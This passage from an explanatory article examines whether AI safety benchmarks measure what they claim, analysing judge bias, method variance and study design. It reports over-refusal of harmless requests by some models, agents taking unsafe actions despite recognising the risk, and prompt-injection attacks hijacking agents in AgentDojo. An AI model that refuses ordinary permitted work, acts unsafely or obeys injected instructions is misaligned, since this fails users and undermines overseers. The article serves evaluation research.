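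The larger sample doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated either, since its interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.48. The result also depends on a few models. The three that did best on AgentHarm (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B) are among the four worst on R-Judge, and without them the correlation would be +0.71. That is not a better estimate, because removing the cases that fit worst after seeing the data will nearly always raise a correlation. But it suggests testing whether general suspicion raises a model's AgentHarm score and lowers its specificity. Claude 3 Haiku fits this idea, as it refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Across 17 models, however, AgentHarm scores were uncorrelated with refusals of harmless requests (−0.01).

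A confidence interval can understate how uncertain a correlation is. Across the first nine models, specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 (interval about 0.43 to 0.97), but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16, below that range. Such intervals are calculated as if the models were a random sample from one population, but researchers usually start with models that are familiar or easy to run.

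### A second comparison of agent tests

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. Kendall's W across the four rankings was 0.10 (p = 0.94), based on the 11 models with complete results. Random rankings from four tests would average 0.25. Some of the published scores, where higher means less safe, are:

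| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it adds almost nothing to this comparison. The other three tests measure different traits with different scorers, so low agreement among them has as many possible causes as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

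The AgentDojo column may also be reversed. As published, it shows that hidden instructions hijacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro every time, although the same models resisted every hidden instruction in InjecAgent. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, which documents a widely used version of the test, reports attack success rates of 8.5% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o. The page also describes the "security" measure in two conflicting ways, as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. Li and colleagues calculated their column as 1 minus security. If security meant attack success, the column would give the share of attacks resisted.

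They interpret the scores of 1.00 as real, arguing that capable agents follow all instructions and that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workplaces. Debenedetti and colleagues also found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. But the rankings would be just as consistent across workplaces if the column were reversed, and in 2024 the attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time.

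The conclusion depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. W is 0.19 when recalculated from the published scores with a correction for ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. Much of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on every test. Agreement among the other ten would still not be clearly better than chance. Until someone checks the original logs, the W of 0.10 is poor evidence that agent safety tests disagree.

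### Harmful requests in chat and in agent tasks

One comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave models 50 StrongREJECT requests in ordinary chat, each with three published jailbreak templates, and compared the results with those from AgentHarm. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA scores, the rank correlation across 19 models was +0.72. The 95% interval, from resampling the companies that developed the models, is 0.17 to 0.97.

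One test requires several steps with tools and the other a single written reply, but both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. Their correlation is therefore evidence that this trait can carry over between settings. The chat test correlated at only +0.21 with InjecAgent and −0.11 with R-Judge specificity, as one would expect if those two measure other traits.

A common grader would weaken this inference, and the two tests come close to having one. GPT-4o-mini graded parts of AgentHarm, and GPT-4o graded the chat replies. Both are OpenAI models and could share a bias in favour of certain models' writing. Three points make this an unlikely explanation for the whole correlation:

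- Most AgentHarm checks are fixed conditions in a program, which leaves the language model little to decide.
- When Gemini regraded the chat replies, the two sets of model scores correlated at 0.98.
- When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini, the correlation with the chat test fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

Two scoring methods can also differ even when their judge models are related. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that six evaluators built on one judge model differed substantially in how well they agreed with people.

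Alexandra Souly worked on both StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and both give the worst safety scores to models that help competently rather than merely agree to help. Less skilled models could therefore look safe on both. Adjusting for scores on the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA removes some of this shared effect of skill, but not the part due to skills those tests don't measure.

Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, which makes the correlation more uncertain. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would be 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

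### The same scenarios in different roles

A more direct way to study the effect of role is to keep the scenario and change what the model has to do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 records in which an agent did something risky, and gave them to nine models in three forms:

| Test | What the model does | Average pass rate |
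|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Says whether a short description of the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Says whether the full record is risky | 78% |
| Execution | Takes over just before the risky action | 13% |

All 328 records were risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two tests. The scorer differs too, since a "yes" is enough to pass when judging, but an action passes only if a language model gives it the highest of four safety scores. The questions also draw attention to risk, whereas with the standard agent prompt, the model is only told to complete the task. Adding safety guidelines to that prompt raised GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test from 9% to 54%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 16% to 69%. Much of the gap between judging and acting therefore seems to come from the instructions rather than the role.

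*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) turned 157 R-Judge records into tests of how 20 models act. The model writes its reasoning and its next action in one reply, which avoids asking it a leading question about risk. Panels of language model judges then rate separately whether the reasoning recognises the risk and whether the action is safe. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but some still acted unsafely. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way to do the task existed, and in 27% to 40% when the only safe choice was not to carry out the request as given.

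## Study designs that separate harm from method

Many comparisons so far have changed two things at once. Gringras changed the scorer along with the response format, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts along with the scorer when they compared harms across benchmarks. A crossed study avoids this by measuring every harm with every combination of format and scorer.

### A crossed study of four harms

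Suppose an evaluator tests 60 models on fraud, malware, privacy and harassment. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's data, benchmark results agreed well for fraud and malware but poorly for privacy and harassment, so this set covers both cases. The evaluator writes 100 situations for each harm and turns each one into a multiple-choice question and an open-ended request. The unsafe options should come from models' replies to the open-ended request, so that both versions test the same behaviour. The order of the options should vary, and the safe options should not all begin with an apology.

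A program reads the letters chosen in the multiple-choice answers. Two judges from different developers grade every open answer by the same rubric, and a trained classifier grades it too. Ideally, neither judge belongs to a model family under test. The judges return scores from 1 to 5, so the evaluator can try other thresholds later without regrading the answers. Two people also grade a random sample of ten answers for each combination of model and harm.

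So far, the design still confuses format with scorer, because a program scores one format and judges score the other. A third condition connects them. The models see the multiple-choice question with its options, write out an answer and end with a letter. A program scores the letter, and the judges and the classifier score the text with the letter removed. With invented scores, the gap between formats then divides into three steps:

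| Condition | Scorer | Safe answers | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shown, letter only | Program | 34% | |
| Options shown, written answer | Program | 38% | Writing before choosing |
| Options shown, written answer | Judge | 46% | The scorer |
| No options, written answer | Judge | 53% | The options |

Reporting only the top and bottom rows would make the whole 19-point gap look like an effect of format. In this example, 8 of those points come from the scorer, because the program and the judge differed by 8 points on the same texts. The evaluator can repeat the subtraction for each model to check whether the scorer shifts every model's score by the same amount or is a source of method variance.

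The whole study needs the following:

| Part | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model responses | 60 models × 4 harms × 100 items × 3 conditions | 72,000 |
| Letters read by a program | 24,000 × 2 conditions | 48,000 |
| Gradings by the two judges | 48,000 written answers × 2 | 96,000 |
| Gradings by the classifier | 48,000 written answers | 48,000 |
| Human labels | 60 models × 4 harms × 10 answers × 2 conditions × 2 people | 9,600 |

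Without the third condition, the totals would be 48,000 responses, 72,000 gradings of text by the judges and classifier, and 4,800 human labels. The larger version still seems feasible, since Gringras's main study had about 60,000 scored answers. Human labeling is probably the main expense, as 9,600 labels at two minutes each would take 320 hours.

If a model is safe 80% of the time on one harm, the standard error of its measured safety rate is 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 13 points with ten human-graded answers. Ten answers are too few to rank models on a single harm, so the human labels are used to check the judges rather than as another method in the matrix.

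### Reading the correlations

The earlier equation for one score had a single method term. In the crossed study it can have two:

x = λT + φF + σS + e

F is the model's response to the format, S is its response to the scorer, and φ and σ are their weights. Suppose that every score has the same weights, that the two harms correlate at r = 0.4, and that formats, scorers and traits are unrelated. Comparing different harms then gives these correlations, with λ² = 0.50, φ² = 0.15 and σ² = 0.20:

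| Two scores for different harms | Formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, same scorer | λ²r + φ² + σ² | 0.55 |
| Same format, different scorers | λ²r + φ² | 0.35 |
| Different formats, same scorer | λ²r + σ² | 0.40 |
| Different formats, different scorers | λ²r | 0.20 |

Subtracting the last row from the second gives the share of variance due to format, and subtracting it from the third gives the share due to the scorer. If the two judges share a bias, it also raises the correlations between different scorers, so the subtraction underestimates the scorer's share.

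When two judges grade the same answers for the same harm, their scores will agree partly because the model happened to write a good or bad set of answers that day. With 100 items, an evaluator can avoid this by correlating one judge's scores on 50 items with the other judge's scores on the other 50, which requires no extra answers or grading.

### Models from one family

A sample of 60 models contains fewer than 60 independent cases, because developers release several sizes and versions of a model with much the same training data and safety training, and other people fine-tune them further. If one family happens to do well on privacy and badly on fraud, including four of its models counts the same coincidence four times as evidence that the two traits are negatively related.

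The size of the problem depends on how alike the relatives are. For two scores that are really unrelated, chance correlations vary about as much as they would with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

independent models, where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between relatives on the two scores. With 15 families of four and correlations of 0.7 between relatives, 60 models are worth about 24. An observed correlation would then have to exceed about 0.40 to pass the usual 5% test, instead of 0.25.

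Adding more versions of the same models helps little. It is better to add more model families, and to resample whole families when calculating confidence intervals, as Desai and colleagues did. Resampling by family makes the intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but it cannot correct for a sample that leaves out most of the world's developers.

### Factor models for crossed scores

Subtracting average correlations assumes equal weights. Factor models estimate a separate weight for each score. With four harms and four methods (letters, two judges and a classifier), there are 16 scores per model, and these have 136 variances and covariances between them. Psychologists use three main versions:

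| Version | Equation for harm j and method k | Main assumption | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, correlated methods | x = λT + μM + e | Traits are unrelated to methods | 60 |
| Correlated uniquenesses | x = λT + u, where u may correlate between scores from one method | Methods are unrelated to each other | 62 |
| One method fewer, CTC(M−1) | x = λT + e for the reference method, x = λT + μM + e for the others | The trait is whatever the reference method measures | 53 |

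Here T varies by harm, M by method, and λ, μ and e by score. The **correlated traits, correlated methods** model is the closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning. It allows harms to be related and judges to share biases, but it is known to be hard to estimate. When Herbert Marsh and Michael Bailey tried it on 435 real and simulated matrices in 1991, they got impossible results about three-quarters of the time, such as negative variances or correlations above 1.

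One cause is small samples. The crossed study would estimate 60 values from 60 models, many of them related. A deeper cause is that different explanations can fit the data equally well. David Kenny and Deborah Kashy showed in 1992 that when the weights are equal, the model has no unique solution, however large the sample. The method-heavy tests from the first worked example, with methods that correlate at 0.5, illustrate this:

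| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait | 36% | 60.5% |
| Variance from the method | 49% | 24.5% |
| Correlation between traits | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between methods | 0.50 | 0 |
| Convergent correlation | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Same-method correlation | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Control correlation | 0.353 | 0.353 |

No amount of data of this kind can distinguish A, where the judges share a bias, from B, where they share none and the harms are more closely related. This is because anything that affects all 16 scores alike can be interpreted as either a general tendency to be safe or a bias common to every scorer. In real data the weights are never exactly equal, so a unique solution usually exists, but it depends on small differences between weights that cannot be estimated well from 60 models.

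The **correlated uniquenesses** model drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of two scores correlate if both scores come from the same method. In Marsh and Bailey's comparison, it nearly always gave a proper solution. But it does so by assuming that methods are unrelated, which is hard to defend for two language model judges. On the data in the table, it would always lead to explanation B, so if A were true, the evaluator would attribute 60.5% of the variance to the trait when the right figure was 36%.

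In **CTC(M−1)**, which Michael Eid proposed in 2000, the evaluator picks a reference method, and the method factors describe how the other methods depart from it. This usually makes estimation easier, and the evaluator can learn, for example, how much of a judge's scoring a better measure could predict. The trait is not free of method, because it includes the reference method's biases, so choosing a different reference can change the results. Human grading would be the natural reference, but people would have to grade far more than ten answers per harm.

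An evaluator can also skip total scores and analyse each verdict. In AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, NIST, the US standards agency, used generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 models and three benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of items and divide up the variance. For the crossed study, such a model could predict the log-odds of a safe verdict as the sum of these terms:

- the average effects of the format and the scorer
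- the difficulty of the item
- the model's general level
- the model's departures from that level for each harm, format and scorer

The spread of the format and scorer departures from the model's general level measures method variance directly. This spread doesn't include a bias that all the scorers share, which remains part of the general level.

### How large method variance is in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much method variance matters in practice. Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley reanalysed 70 multitrait-multimethod studies in 1987 and attributed about 26% of the variance in a typical measure to method, compared with about 42% to the trait. Paul Spector called the usual view an "urban legend" in 2006, because using one method for two variables does not automatically inflate their correlation. In 2010 Charles Lance and colleagues attributed about 18% of the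 variance to method and 40% to traits, and argued that random error largely cancels the inflation.

In the equation for one score, if λ² = 0.40 and μ² = 0.18, two traits measured by the same method correlate at 0.40r + 0.18, where r is their true correlation. A true correlation of 0.3 is observed as 0.30, but a true correlation of 0 is observed as 0.18, and one of 0.6 as 0.42. The reduction from multiplying by 0.40 and the inflation from adding 0.18 therefore cancel only when the true correlation is near 0.3. This cancellation also applies only to correlations between traits. Errors in individual scores do not cancel, and someone choosing between two models needs those scores to be right.

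The estimates also depend on how the analyst defines the method. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, Schimmack disputes Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello's 2018 analysis of the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. They fitted one method factor to all the indirect tests of attitudes to race, politics and the self. The race test and its short version had weights of only 0.11 and 0.02 on that factor, so method explained 0.11 × 0.02 = 0.002 of their correlation of 0.52. Schimmack analysed the race measures alone and added a method factor for the variants of the test. The fit improved, and the estimated share of valid variance fell from 43% to 22%.

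Bar-Anan and Vianello objected that an analyst needs several traits to identify method variance. The objection is reasonable, since what the race tests share could be a real attitude that questionnaires miss, and a better model fit cannot distinguish that attitude from method variance. But a factor that spans several traits detects only the method effects that recur across them. If a judge misgraded privacy explanations but graded fraud correctly, its errors would barely affect the same-method correlations in the crossed study. Comparing scorers within each harm would show the disagreement, and human labels would help decide which scorer was wrong.

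### Prompt changes as methods

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the language of traits and methods to the wording of prompts. It converts each answer to a point in a space, for example one with economic and social axes for political opinions. It then measures how far the points move when the evaluator rephrases the question, changes the language or assigns the model a role. The basic equation is

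Δ(observed) = Δ(trait) + Δ(method) + error

The paraphrase instability score is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre. If four rewordings produce answers at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the centre is (1, 1) and the score is √2, or about 1.4. The language score is the average distance between the centres for different languages, divided by the paraphrase instability score. Without this division, a model whose answers vary widely within one language could look especially sensitive to translation.

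These usefully measure how much a result depends on wording, a source of error that the crossed study handles only by using many items. The framework does not follow Campbell and Fiske's design, because it does not cross traits with methods. It has nine metrics under three traits and a heading for judges, and most metrics pair one trait with one kind of change. Instability is also both a trait in the framework and the change in results that a different method produces.

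Converting text to points is itself a scoring step, and a poor conversion could hide the differences that matter. The framework requires small changes in meaning to move the points only slightly, so it excludes arithmetic, logic and code. Harmful help can have the same problem, since a reply that explains a fraud in general terms and one that adds the missing step may lie close together but deserve opposite verdicts. One of the nine metrics, a judge bias score, covers changes to the judge, but it would not detect a bias that stays the same under those changes.

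### Reporting both formats and the whole scoring set-up

Most proposals require less of evaluators than a crossed study does. Gringras wants every safety evaluation to report multiple-choice and open-ended scores side by side, and considers the cost low. This would prevent a developer from publishing only the more flattering score. However, it would not show whether a gap between the scores came from the answer options or from the judge, and the judge's errors would remain in the open-ended score. The low cost estimate is also doubtful if it includes validating the judge.

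For a product in which people only type requests and read replies, an open-ended score with a well-tested judge is the relevant one, and a multiple-choice score adds little. Gringras goes too far, in this case, in considering a score in one format alone uninterpretable. The more modest suggestion to calculate scores twice, once counting unreadable answers as unsafe and once leaving them out, deserves wider use. The difference shows how much the score depends on the program that reads the answers.

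Khan and Hadfield-Menell focus on the scorer. They want developers to publish the judge model, its version and settings, the scoring prompt, the rubric, the scale, the threshold, the policy text, any examples, evidence of calibration and the rule for combining verdicts. They also want developers to report which other protocols they considered and whether the conclusion holds when the protocol changes.

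Disclosing how responses were scored lets others rerun the scoring or notice that two supposedly independent results came from the same judge. It doesn't correct the scores, so results from different judges remain hard to compare even when both judges are fully described. Reporting results under alternative scorers is more informative because it shows which conclusions depend on the scorer, though it can't reveal an error that the scorers share.

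Judges can also go out of date, since one that worked on short refusals may fail on the longer, partly helpful replies of newer models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suspect something like this in the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. They recommend repeatedly testing judges on current outputs, separately for each harm, and especially on long replies and refusals that include an explanation. They suggest that benchmark builders release difficult labelled sets for this purpose. Recalibrating this way removes errors that grow over time, but not any bias from the people who label the calibration set. A public set could also end up in the next judge's training data.

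They also recommend limiting claims to harms on which different tests agree. They advise using at least two benchmarks for malware, illegal activity and financial advice, where agreement fell just short of their criterion. Because the differences there were under 0.03, the case for treating malware differently from fraud is weak, but using two benchmarks is sensible for any harm.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the practices behind these problems by having 29 reviewers assess 445 benchmark papers from machine learning and natural language processing conferences, most of them about capabilities. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, language model judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar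 topic. These shares are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Three items on their checklist deal with method variance:

- Control for unrelated tasks that may affect the results.
- Assess how constraints on the format affect performance.
- Check automatic reading of answers for accuracy, consistency and bias.

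One suggestion is to test separately whether a model can follow the required format, and to let it try again if it fails. This would remove much of the penalty for models that can answer correctly but put the answer letter in the wrong place. It would not correct for changes in a model's behavior caused by showing it the options, or for a judge's stylistic preferences.

Yu and colleagues add that rating scales should be justified. Of the 36 safety benchmarks in their review that distinguished levels of severity, only 14 based the levels on research, industry standards or usage policies. A scale with such a basis would reduce disagreement between rubrics, but different judges could still misapply it in the same way.

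### Standards for automated tests

Official guidance has not gone as far as these proposals. On 30 January 2026, NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark evaluations. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period ended on 31 March, and in early December NIST's updates still listed no final version. The draft deals mainly with capabilities, and Gringras notes that it does not require results in paired formats.

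The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published more specific advice on judges in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft, advises evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, to look for bias and poor calibration in the grader, and to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It also advises them to decide deliberately whether to automate, because automation favours whatever a machine can score easily.

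Using one grader for all models removes differences in severity between graders, but the grader can still be biased, for example by scoring models from its own family too highly. The guidance also leaves out refusal testing, tests of agents and tests of how models tend to behave, which together make up most of AI safety evaluation. Its advice on checking graders transfers easily to these areas, but the document does not require it there.

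MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes a different approach in AILuminate, its benchmark of twelve kinds of hazard, where an ensemble of evaluator models grades the replies. What an ensemble achieves depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on whether the members make the same mistakes. The table shows three hypothetical scorers, each of which wrongly flags 10% of safe replies and misses 10% of unsafe ones:

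| Rule | Errors | Safe replies flagged | Unsafe replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Independent | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one flag is enough | Independent | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Either rule | Identical | 10% | 10% |

Taking the majority vote of a panel of scorers removes much of the error specific to any one scorer. Counting a reply as harmful when any scorer flags it misses fewer harmful replies but wrongly flags more harmless ones. If the scorers always make the same errors, neither rule reduces them.

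### Correcting judges with human labels

Human labels can do more than show whether a judge is good enough. They can correct its scores. One method, common in medical testing, starts from the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies it flags) and specificity (the share of safe replies it passes):

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and it flags 26% of a model's replies, the corrected rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%. This corrects the level of the score, but applying the same two values to all models does not remove method variance, because it rescales every score in the same way.

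Correcting two models' results with the same judge specificity can make the comparison worse. Suppose both models are unsafe 20% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses from each. Its specificity is 90% for the first model but 80% for the second, which writes long explanations that the judge misclassifies as harmful help. The judge therefore flags 26% of the first model's responses and 34% of the second's. Correcting both with a specificity of 90% gives 20% and 30%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 10.

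A better method estimates the judge's error separately for each model:

corrected score = judge's average over all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) over the labelled sample

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a recent family of methods for combining a few human labels with many machine predictions. If the labelled replies are a random sample, the result matches the human standard on average, however biased the judge is. It therefore removes both the uniform shift and the unequal errors that distort comparisons between models.

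Correcting the judge's score with human labels makes it less precise. In the crossed study, each model gives 400 open-ended answers, and people label 40 of them. Suppose the judge flags 26% of the 400 as unsafe and is 3 points too harsh on the labeled sample, so the corrected rate is 23%. The human labels alone would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 5% of replies, the corrected score has a standard error of about 4 points. If they disagree on 15%, it is about 6 points, hardly better than using the human labels alone. A bad judge therefore saves almost no human work, although it does not bias the corrected score.

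The sample also has to be random within each model. Labelling only the replies that a judge flagged, as in the human audit of jailbreaks, reveals the judge's false alarms but not the harmful replies it missed. The correction can only make scores agree with the people who did the labelling, so for harms on which people disagree, it may replace a judge's bias with that of a particular group of raters.

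### Biases that every scorer shares

Human raters and automated judges read the same text, so a fluent tone or an apology might sway both. Schimmack avoids this problem with the example of a study of 11,284 people, in which self-reported weight correlated at 0.98 with weight on a scale. The scale reading is good evidence for the self-reports because nothing a person says can influence it. Human labels are not independent of a reply's style in this way.

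Correlations cannot separate a shared bias from a general trait, as explanations A and B showed, so the evaluator has to alter the answers and see whether the verdicts change. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests with apologies suggest a way to do this. In the crossed study, the evaluator could add an apology to a copy of each of the 2,400 open answers that people had labelled, then have the two judges and the classifier grade the copies, which adds 7,200 gradings. A change in the verdict is an error, even if all three scorers make it. Giving some of the copies to people who have not seen the originals would test the human raters as well. The evaluator also needs copies with a small but harmful change, which should alter the verdict.

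Such tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for. For some harms, an evaluator can check the outcome instead of judging the text. The evaluator can run a model's code in an isolated environment to see whether the malware works, or plant an invented identity number in an agent's files and search the agent's emails for it. Broken malware passes as safe even if the model was willing to write it, and a search for the number misses a paraphrased secret. But these faults have little to do with apologies or fluent prose, so agreement between an outcome check and a judge would be stronger evidence than agreement between two judges. Harassment has no comparable check, because whether a message harasses someone depends on how people understand it.
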